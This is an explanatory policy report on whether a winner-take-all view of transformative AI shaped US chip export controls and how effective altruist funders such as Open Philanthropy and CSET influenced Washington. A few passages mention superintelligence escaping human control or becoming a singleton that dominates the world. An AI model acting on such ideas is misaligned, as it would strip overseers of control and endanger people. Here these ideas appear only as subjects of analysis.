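# Winner-Take-All Views of Transformative AI and the Influence of Effective Altruist Funders on US AI Policy

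## The claim, the funders and the policies in dispute

Since about 2017, American officials, technology executives and researchers have argued over whether the United States is in a race with China to build advanced artificial intelligence, and over what the winner would get. On the winner-take-all view, whoever first builds a powerful enough system gains an advantage that rivals cannot undo. Some critics hold that this view became the basis of US AI policy, that wealthy donors and AI companies paid to spread it, and that Washington has since abandoned it. The donors they mean mostly come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI.

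The technology goes by several names. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation at the center of the dispute, defined transformative AI only by its effects, as AI that brings on a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution (*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities, as AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Definitions vary, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets the bar at matching the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond the best humans.

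*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, contains most of the critics' case. According to the article, the Biden administration cut China off from advanced chips partly because it believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. A group of technology leaders, investors and foundations appears to have shaped that thinking. Under Donald Trump, several senior officials rejected the idea that AGI was close, and winning the race came to mean getting the world to run on American technology. Transformer discloses that its main funder is one of the foundations the article names, which is relevant because the article puts most of the blame on companies.

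The claim breaks into three statements, each of which could be true while the others are false:

1. A winner-take-all view of transformative AI shaped US policy.
2. Effective altruist foundations and technology companies promoted that view.
3. Both parties have moved away from it.

Even if foundations did pay for papers about a decisive race, officials may have decided to deny China the best chips for ordinary military reasons. Or they may have come to believe in a decisive race without any donor's influence. An administration can also change its chip rules without changing its view of the race, or the reverse.

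So each statement needs its own evidence. To show that the belief shaped policy, one has to know officials' reasons and have some idea of what they would have done without it. A list of grants doesn't provide that information. A grant to an institute that studies AI is also not in itself a grant for the winner-take-all view, so someone has to check what the grantees argued. The statement about both parties goes further than Transformer, which reports a change of mind in the Trump White House but not among Democrats.

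### Winning everything and merely winning

The winner-take-all view takes its standard term, "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The term means a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe how proponents of the view expect AI to produce such a lead. AGI would automate most or all labor, and large groups of AI systems working together would then speed up economic and technical progress. A country far ahead in both could turn that lead into military superiority. On this view, going first is urgent only if three further things hold: AGI is feasible soon, a nation's security depends on who gets the advantage, and some rival is racing too.

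*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known example of the winner-take-all view. He wrote that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world is at stake in the race to AGI.

Senator Ted Cruz expressed the broader race narrative, in which the US and China are in an AI race that America must win, when he announced a Senate hearing on "Winning the AI Race". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him as saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and to spare developers European-style regulation. Cruz did not imply that the loser could never recover. A country could lead in AI one year and trail the next, as happens with cars or solar panels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to call such competition a race, because a race has a finish line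 and "there is no GDP race". They add that without a decisive advantage at the end, other nations may catch up in time.

If losing is permanent, it makes sense to keep chips from a rival at almost any cost to the American firms that sell them, but if the contest is an ordinary one, selling the chips and keeping the rival dependent on them may be better. Much depends on diffusion, the spread of AI use through an economy or across countries. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), point out that if transformative AI spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

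Much of the public record fits either the race narrative or the winner-take-all view. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces an Axios report on private conversations with President Biden's top officials, who said in effect that every move aimed to keep China from getting to AI first. The officials may have feared permanent defeat, or they may have wanted to lead in an important industry, as any government would. The quotation is strong evidence for the race narrative but only weak evidence for the winner-take-all view.

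Among the critics, Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concluded that the narrative of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His finding concerns this strong version of the race narrative. It does not show that China is uninterested in competing, and Beijing has said since 2017 that it aims to be a world leader in AI by 2030.

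### Effective altruism and its largest funder

Effective altruism (EA) began with a concern for global poverty. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if we ought to ruin our clothes to save a drowning child in front of us, we ought also to give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance should not matter. An AFP explainer in The Standard traces what followed. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which uses data to compare charities. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Singer recalls in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that early members found some charities do hundreds of times more good than others. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011.

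Some effective altruists reasoned that doing the most good should include helping people not yet born. They came to hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority, a position they call longtermism. Because extinction would rule out all future lives, they argue, even a small chance of preventing it could outweigh a great deal of certain good now. The movement also overlapped with the rationalists, an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. By 2019, according to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, leading effective altruists ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the coming century. Global poverty and factory-farmed animals remained major causes.

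Effective altruism has no membership roll and no leader. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it. The movement's most famous donor, the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, was sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud in 2024, and the scandal did the movement lasting damage. Several people whom outsiders count as effective altruists reject the label, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. "Effective altruist funder" is therefore a loose description that fits some donors better than others.

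It fits Open Philanthropy best. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and said then that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The money has gone to work on malaria vaccines, lead poisoning, farm animals and housing policy as well as AI.

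Karnofsky had been skeptical about AI risk, and in 2012 he wrote a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute. By 2016 he had changed his mind, and he gave his reasons in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, using the foundation's three standard tests. On importance, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more and thought the stakes were large enough to make up for the uncertainty. On neglect, he found few organizations working on the risks and almost no large private funders apart from Elon Musk. He had worried most about tractability, or whether money spent so early could help, but he came to think it could because some technical problems were ready to work on and philanthropy is good at slowly building up a field.

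Both sides of the current dispute can find support in that 2016 essay. Karnofsky warned that if institutions ended up "racing" to deploy powerful AI, they might take too few precautions, which is a reason to avoid a race. But he also feared that authoritarians could misuse transformative AI with lasting or even permanent effects on the whole world, which could easily lead someone to want democracies to get it first.

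Grants have grown quickly. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* counts $330 million by 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Justen's total since 2016, "more than $530M", is lower than these figures imply, so the counts evidently include different things. None of these totals measures policy work. Coefficient Giving's annual figures cover technical safety research, security and building up the field. According to Campos and Schiff, the foundation turned toward policy after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2026 it hired a new head for its AI policy work in Washington.

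The other funders in the critics' account are technology companies and investors. They often oppose the effective altruist funders, but the two groups overlap at Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna invested in it early, and Karnofsky, who is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, joined its staff in 2025.

### How private money reaches a public rule

A foundation grant pays people to work on a question the foundation thinks is important. The grant influences policy slowly, when those people publish, testify, advise officials or take government jobs.

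Think tanks turn research into reports, proposed rules and hearing testimony that officials can use. Their staff may also move into government and take their ideas with them.

A policy fellowship pays for a specialist to work in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. The Horizon Fellowship, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, placed AI fellows in all three during the Biden presidency.

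Lobbying money pays representatives to press lawmakers and officials directly on a particular bill or rule. Federal law requires lobbyists to report much of this spending, so it is easier to trace than the influence of a grant.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It can affect policy by helping to decide who sits in Congress and by showing sitting members the electoral risk of opposing its donors.

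Super PACs spent the largest openly political sums. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that in the 2026 elections Public First, which favors stricter AI rules and whose backers include Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation and has the support of the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. A federal law has to pass both chambers and escape a veto, so the side trying to block or dilute one needs less influence than the side trying to pass it.

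"Policy spending" can mean federal money spent on AI or private money spent to influence AI policy, and people debating this subject often switch between the two meanings. As an example of the first, Transformer puts the Pentagon's AI budget request at roughly $800 million for 2021 and $1.8 billion for 2024. The second covers all five channels above. A rise in federal spending does not by itself show who lobbied for it, and a large grant program may not change the federal budget at all.

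The best-known policies in dispute are restrictions. Since October 2022, US export controls, which restrict sales abroad, have limited China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. They are the main example of compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling access to the chips it needs. The Framework for AI Diffusion, a Biden administration rule of January 2025, limited chip exports worldwide to control the spread of AI chips. Such rules cost the Treasury little and mainly cost chip companies lost sales, so anyone who looks for the funders' influence only in federal budgets is likely to miss it.

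### Timeline, 2014 to 2026

- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2016: Open Philanthropy makes the risks of advanced AI a priority.
- 2017: China's State Council announces its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Open Philanthropy makes a $30 million grant to OpenAI.
- 2021: The National Security Commission on AI, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as chair, calls for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment.
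- October 2022: The Biden administration imposes broad controls on chip exports to China. ChatGPT appears the next month.
- 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*. A congressional commission on China recommends a program to reach AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the Framework for AI Diffusion. Trump takes office and revokes Biden's executive order on AI.
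- May 2025: The Trump administration withdraws the Framework.
- July and August 2025: The White House publishes an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launch Leading the Future.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- September 2026: After AI company leaders call for slower development, the Defense Department posts the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports.
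- November and December 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode from the effective altruist careers organization 80,000 Hours, judges that both parties probably have majorities for restoring and strengthening export controls on China.

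## The case that the first to build transformative AI wins

The argument for the winner-take-all view has four steps. First, AI systems become good at AI research, which speeds up progress. Second, a small lead over rivals becomes a large one. Third, the leader turns that lead into military and economic power. Fourth, it uses that power to stop anyone from catching up. Only the fourth step makes the victory permanent, and several of the reports and speeches that people cite as examples of the view do not include it.

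### From faster research to a larger lead

A shortage of skilled researchers limits how fast a lab can improve its AI. A lab whose AI could do the research would escape that limit, because it could run as many copies of that AI as its chips allowed. The copies would design a better system, which would take over the research, and the cycle would repeat. Writers on AI call this recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. It is the starting point of the winner-take-all view, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the "dominance doctrine".

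In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei describes how such a lab might have a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of one AI model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He reports that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and that this substantially speeds up work on the next generation of models. He thinks that in a year or two, one generation might be able to build the next by itself. Amodei runs a leading lab, so he is unusually well informed but also has a commercial interest in these claims. In June 2026, Anthropic published a report on its progress toward recursive self-improvement, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* ranked as more important than the company's public fight with the Commerce Department.

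AI that only speeds up coding would not cause an intelligence explosion. If people must still do a tenth of the work at the old pace, research can go at most ten times as fast, however quick the AI is at the rest. So the argument assumes that AI takes over nearly all of the research, including choosing which ideas are worth trying. It also assumes that chips and electricity, which experiments need, don't become the new limit. Proponents reply that AI will help design and build better chips too. Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, credits better algorithms with probably half or more of AI progress, which leaves room for gains without new hardware.

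If progress compounds like this, the lab that starts the cycle first will pull away from labs that have not started. Many who hold this view add that the gap can then only widen, so even a small head start becomes insurmountable. In a pitch deck quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Anthropic made a commercial version of this claim, telling investors that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

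### What a half-year lead is worth

The claim is stronger when AI progress is faster, because the same lead in time then gives a larger lead in capability. Suppose that the capability of the best AI doubles every T years, and that the follower trails the leader by L years. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). With a lead of half a year, the factor is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, if capability doubles once a year. If automated research cuts the doubling time to a tenth of a year, about five weeks, the same lead gives a factor of 2^5, or 32.

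The factor takes time to grow from 1.4 to 32. In the table below, each side's capability doubles every year until it reaches 1, which stands for AI good enough to automate research, and then doubles every tenth of a year. The follower reaches 1 six months after the leader.

| Months since the leader automated research | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
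| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 5.7 | 0.8 | 6.7 times |
| 6 | 32 | 1 | 32 times |
| 9 | 181 | 5.7 | 32 times |

The leader's advantage grows very fast for six months, then stays at a factor of 32 once the follower's own research speeds up. The lead in time is still six months. A year after the leader automated research, the follower reaches the capability of 32 that the leader had at six months. If 32 is enough to build, say, a missile defense that really works, the follower can build one too, six months later. So the leader has about six months to do something its rival cannot undo. If it doesn't, and progress later stalls because chips or good ideas run short, the follower will catch up six months after the leader stalls.

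The case is weaker if the follower steals the leader's work and trails by only a month, since the factor at the fast pace is then 1.8. It is stronger if a chip shortage slows the follower, so that its capability doubles only every fifth of a year once it has automated research. The factor then passes 32, reaches about 180 a year after the leader automated research, and keeps rising. This is the best argument for chip controls on the winner-take-all view, because without some such handicap the follower's capability grows as fast as the leader's.

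Another difficulty with the example is that "capability" has no agreed unit. A lab with 32 times the research output will not necessarily get 32 times as many useful weapons, and the arithmetic does not establish how much capability it takes to win a war.

### From a lead to dominance

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, and the Iraqis had plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to guided weapons, better sensors, better tank sights and similar advantages, which he says amounted to a lead of 20 to 30 years.

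He then argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years in AI would give about the same advantage as the coalition's lead of 20 or 30 years. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he thinks a lead of months could plausibly be enough, because a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from much smarter ones. The first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down a rival's forces by hacking before anyone had built new weapons.

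Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would probably be decisive even against China, which has hundreds of nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq had none. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, drones the size of mice to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Amodei is more tentative. He is not confident that nuclear deterrence would survive, because powerful AI might locate submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He also says a country might fall to AI surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense.

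All of this assumes that inventions, such as a design for a missile interceptor, can be turned into large numbers of working weapons while the leader is still ahead. Aschenbrenner admits that the limits of science and the frictions along the way are unknown, but he thinks no godlike advances are necessary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* records an objection from the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

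The economic route to dominance is slower. Aschenbrenner thinks growth of tens of percent a year is plausible once robots do most physical work. An economy that grows by 30% a year is almost 14 times as large after ten years, whereas one that grows by 3% is only a third larger. But the leader would gain that much only if the follower missed the boom for most of a decade, which seems unlikely if the follower trails by months. So the economic argument depends on either a much longer lead or a military victory first.

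The last step is to stop rivals for good. A leader with overwhelming force could order other countries to close their AI projects, or destroy the projects. Aschenbrenner would prefer a settlement in which the US, once it was clearly going to win, promised not to interfere in China's affairs and shared the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on the technology. He doesn't think a treaty would work before then. The US and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have gained much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by cheating with a secret crash program.

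Bostrom doubted that a human leader would necessarily use such an advantage, noting that the US did not use its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 to take control of the world. Rivals may also attack before the leader secures its advantage. Aschenbrenner expects a country that believes it is about to fall permanently behind to have a tremendous incentive to strike its enemy's data centers while it still can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, accepts that the only country with superintelligence would have an overwhelming advantage, comparing it to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. But the paper advises against trying for a monopoly because rivals would sabotage the attempt.

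The case also assumes that the leader can control its own AI. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, this assumption separates people who expect the first country to dominate from people who expect superintelligence to escape human control and perhaps cause human extinction. The two groups largely agree about how fast and how powerful AI will become. If the second group is right, the country that builds superintelligence first would suffer the same outcome as everyone else.

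Someone who accepts all four steps will find it hard to recommend restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the conclusion, model the argument as a prisoner's dilemma between two powers. If neither races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. Both therefore race, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. Only the order of the payoffs matters. The 0 stands for domination by the winner. If a country that stayed out could recover later, its payoff might be higher than the 2 from a dangerous race, and it would then do better to let its rival race alone.

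### Who holds the whole argument

Bostrom supplied the vocabulary for this argument in 2014. He asked whether a single project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, and he thought the answer depended largely on how fast AI improved. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in hours or days, one project would probably get there alone. If the change took decades, several would probably get there together. At speeds in between, he thought either outcome was possible. He used the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The agency could be a government, a world body or the AI itself. Bostrom considered a race dangerous because haste would crowd out work on safety, and he favored collaboration.

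The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Schmidt chaired, wanted America to lead in AI but does not seem to have expected one country to win permanently. It proposed doubling nondefense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and keeping the US at least two generations ahead of China in chips. One sentence in its *Final Report* (2021) points toward a winner-take-all view, saying that AI advances "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". But the commissioners also wrote that the race for AI supremacy was not like the race to the moon. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called AI "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly", which suggests that one country could not easily keep it to itself. The report's chapter on China, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, recommended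 disentangling only key sectors and holding a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing that would include joint work on climate change.

Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay endorses all four steps, though with words like "plausible" and "seems likely" at the most speculative points. In his chapter summaries, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) posted for a talk, he forecasts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also argues that a big lead is good for safety. With a two-year lead, the US could spend six months making superintelligence controllable, but with a two-month lead it would almost certainly rush ahead.

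Amodei's position is closer to Aschenbrenner's than to the NSCAI's. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he proposed an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, and it would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. If this worked, the democracies might turn their AI superiority into a "durable advantage", as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him, and perhaps bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no rival.

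Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* described the prospect as the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, wrote in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He added that some of its supporters privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

In 2026 Amodei again described the danger, this time as a "runaway advantage". Because each generation of AI can design the next, he wrote, the leader "may" increase its lead and "may" be difficult to catch. He also gave a reason for denying AI to autocracies that applies even if no one wins. If several powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each autocracy could still use its AI to repress its own people so thoroughly that they could never overthrow it. He would therefore keep chips from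 China even if he came to think the winner-take-all view was wrong. Since his policy doesn't prove that he holds the full view, he is a weaker example for the critics than he first appears.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission, used the most dramatic language and gave the least argument for it. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) has as its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it describes as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides which government orders manufacturers must fill first.

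The commissioners' stated reason is that leading in key technologies makes a country stronger than its rivals and richer for decades, above all where it pays to be first. They apply this reasoning to quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI. The chapter's abstract, findings and recommendations don't explain how AGI would let its first owner shut others out. On this evidence, the commission badly wanted the United States to be first, but it is unclear whether its members thought that being first would bring a permanent advantage.

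Statements from politicians and executives in 2026 are harder still to classify. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" from September, and an August essay in which Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Both statements could also describe an ordinary industrial contest. The winner-take-all view does have adherents in military writing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" with which the free world could win the AGI race and survive the victory.

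In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) thinks many American leaders aim by default for what he calls breakaway dominance, though often without saying so. Drexel is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. By his account, these leaders reason that Britain's steam engines and mechanized looms carried British law, language and institutions around the world, and that AI could do the same for whichever country masters it. He considers such a breakaway unlikely, chiefly because Chinese labs trail American ones by only months. His claim about what leaders privately assume is an informed observer's impression, and he does not count how many hold the view.

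### The policies that follow

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the practical advice to two priorities: avoid slowing your own AI development, and slow your competitors'. People who worry about the race don't always accept both. Amodei is adamant about slowing China, yet he wants laws requiring AI companies to be open about their safety work, and in his January essay he complained that some US policymakers deny that AI poses any risks.

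The best-known policy is to deny China advanced chips, which Amodei calls perhaps the most important single action available. He argues that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building the country of geniuses very likely falls within those years. If so, the controls only have to work until that period ends. He dismisses the argument that America wins by spreading its technology around the world, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee on behalf of Anthropic, called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

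After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in January 2025, some people concluded that the export controls had failed. Amodei concluded the opposite. In his essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", as quoted by the China and technology newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, he wrote that the releases made the controls "even more existentially important". Anthropic developed the point in its May 2026 policy paper, *Two Scenarios for the US and China in 2028*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the company expected Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese labs stayed close to the frontier anyway, partly by smuggling chips and renting computers abroad, and partly by distillation (training a model on a better model's answers).

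One can support chip controls without accepting the full winner-take-all view. The NSCAI asked for tighter controls in 2021 as part of its plan for a long competition.

Aschenbrenner thinks chips alone won't hold China back. In 2024 he judged that China could make adequate AI chips itself, at two to three times the cost for the same performance. He expected electricity to be the tighter limit, since the largest future data center complexes might need 100 gigawatts. China had added about as much power capacity in a decade as the US has in total, so his second policy is to build generating capacity and data centers quickly in the US. He wanted the largest data centers there and not in "dictatorships that offer easy money". Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that the US would have to raise its electricity production by tens of percent. The China commission's multiyear contracts and priority ratings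 are also meant to speed up building in the US.

Two years later, Anthropic's figures for Huawei suggest that chips have constrained China more than Aschenbrenner expected. However, Anthropic strongly supports the controls, and total capacity is weak evidence of how much a single Chinese lab could devote to one project.

A country that depends on its lead also has to keep its work secret. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they radically improved their security. He wrote that someone could explain the important algorithms in an hour-long phone call. If China stole the finished weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, he thought it could start its own intelligence explosion at once and perhaps overtake the US by taking less care.

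Publishing the weights of the most capable models makes little sense on this view, because it gives rivals what Aschenbrenner feared they would steal. He noted that Yi-34B, a well-known Chinese model, had almost the same design as Meta's openly available Llama 2. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights. According to Chhabra, in September 2025 it stopped selling its models to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities based in restricted regions such as China.

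Some people who expect AI to automate AI research have drawn the opposite conclusion about policy. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, took up the idea in a 2026 report that recommended joint guidelines with China for managing rapid gains in AI capability. The report also recommended that Congress make it possible to build data centers in America.

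## The case that effective altruist funders carried the idea into government

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, twenty months after the Biden administration's first broad chip controls, so the essay can't have inspired them. Critics looking for an earlier source often point to effective altruists. In their account, philosophers at Oxford worked out how AI might give one country or company lasting power. Open Philanthropy, which shared the philosophers' worries, then funded institutes in Washington, where people argued for keeping advanced chips from China. Some of them took jobs in the Biden administration, which adopted the policy.

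### What the critics argue

Jacob Davis made this charge in *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), an article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. He argued that public documents showed longtermists to be "key players" in the decision to impose the October 2022 controls, which many commentators had attributed to ordinary protectionism and hostility to China.

Most of his evidence concerns people who wanted such controls before they existed. Jason Matheny, the first director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had earlier worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford. In September 2020 Matheny urged a House committee to support multilateral export controls on the equipment for making advanced chips. Carrick Flynn, who had helped run an AI governance center at the same institute, wrote a CSET paper in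 February 2020 recommending tighter controls. Saif Khan, a CSET researcher, repeatedly argued for such controls and told the Senate in March 2021 that they would help democracies lead in advanced chips. Davis also includes Schmidt, whose philanthropic venture he considers close to the longtermists.

He wrongly dates the NSCAI's advice on keeping a lead over China in chips to 2019. The commission, on which Matheny served, gave that advice in its 2021 final report. Flynn's paper is better evidence that people close to the movement wanted chip controls well before 2022.

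Davis's conclusions also vary in strength. In 2023 he allowed that longtermists might not have produced the policy directly, and might only have approved of it and followed it closely. In February 2024, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, he wrote that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. His reason was that senior White House figures had, as members or alumni of CSET, spoken and written about using export rules to slow China down. That is good evidence of what those officials wanted, but it doesn't show that CSET was directing them.

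Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, makes a broader argument in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). He thinks a winner-take-all view has "seized Washington" and that most of the chip controls came from two ideas. One was compute governance, which AI safety researchers developed. The other was "choke point technologies", the idea that a country can hold back a rival by denying it a few items the rival can't make itself. Triolo associates this second idea with Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, with China's critics in Congress and with Washington think tanks. He links the two ideas through former CSET staff, who he says drove the policy inside the White House and the Commerce Department and heavily influenced Sullivan. By his account, effective altruists supplied only part of the thinking behind the controls.

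Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) is the most detailed reporting on the money and people involved. It quotes Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown, who objected that Open Philanthropy's network was steering Congress toward speculative dangers and away from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. They also feared that a proposal to license advanced AI developers would protect the biggest companies. The article is strong evidence that the network existed, but much weaker evidence that it was spreading a belief in a decisive race with China. A licensing rule would slow American labs, which anyone trying to win such a race would want to avoid.

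### The grants

Open Philanthropy published most of its grants, so anyone can check this part of the critics' account. The table shows the total grants to the four organizations that critics mention most.

| Recipient | Sum | Date of award | Stated purpose | Share of the recipient's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $101.9 million | 2019 and 2021 | Launch and general support, especially for work on security and AI | Almost all |
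| RAND | $32 million, plus $14 million for biosecurity | From 2023 | Policy training, research on emerging technology, a China studies center | A few percent |
| Horizon fellowships | $2.9 million for the first fellows, then $11.8 million | 2022 and 2023 | Placing AI and biosecurity specialists in policy jobs | At least 40% of recorded grants to Horizon, 2022 to 2024 |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | $14.4 million | From 2017 | AI policy and governance, risks from technology | Not known |

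CSET is the critics' strongest example. It began in January 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August. CSET called Open Philanthropy its main funder. Its other donors are small by comparison. In October 2024, the Hewlett Foundation gave CSET $275,000 for a year's work, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University*.

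The reasons Open Philanthropy gave for the first grant, in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, don't sound like the winner-take-all view. It wrote that national security officials were often "overly focused on technological superiority", a criticism it took from *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig. It thought pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents, arms races and first strikes much more likely, and hoped well-advised officials would take these dangers seriously. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and lead to premature regulation.

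Critics can fairly answer that the work the donor funded matters more than the donor's hopes, and CSET's researchers did argue for denying China chips and chipmaking tools. But that doesn't prove they held a winner-take-all view. When Khan recommended controls in his testimony to Congress, he also asked it to look for ways to work with China to avoid "races to the bottom".

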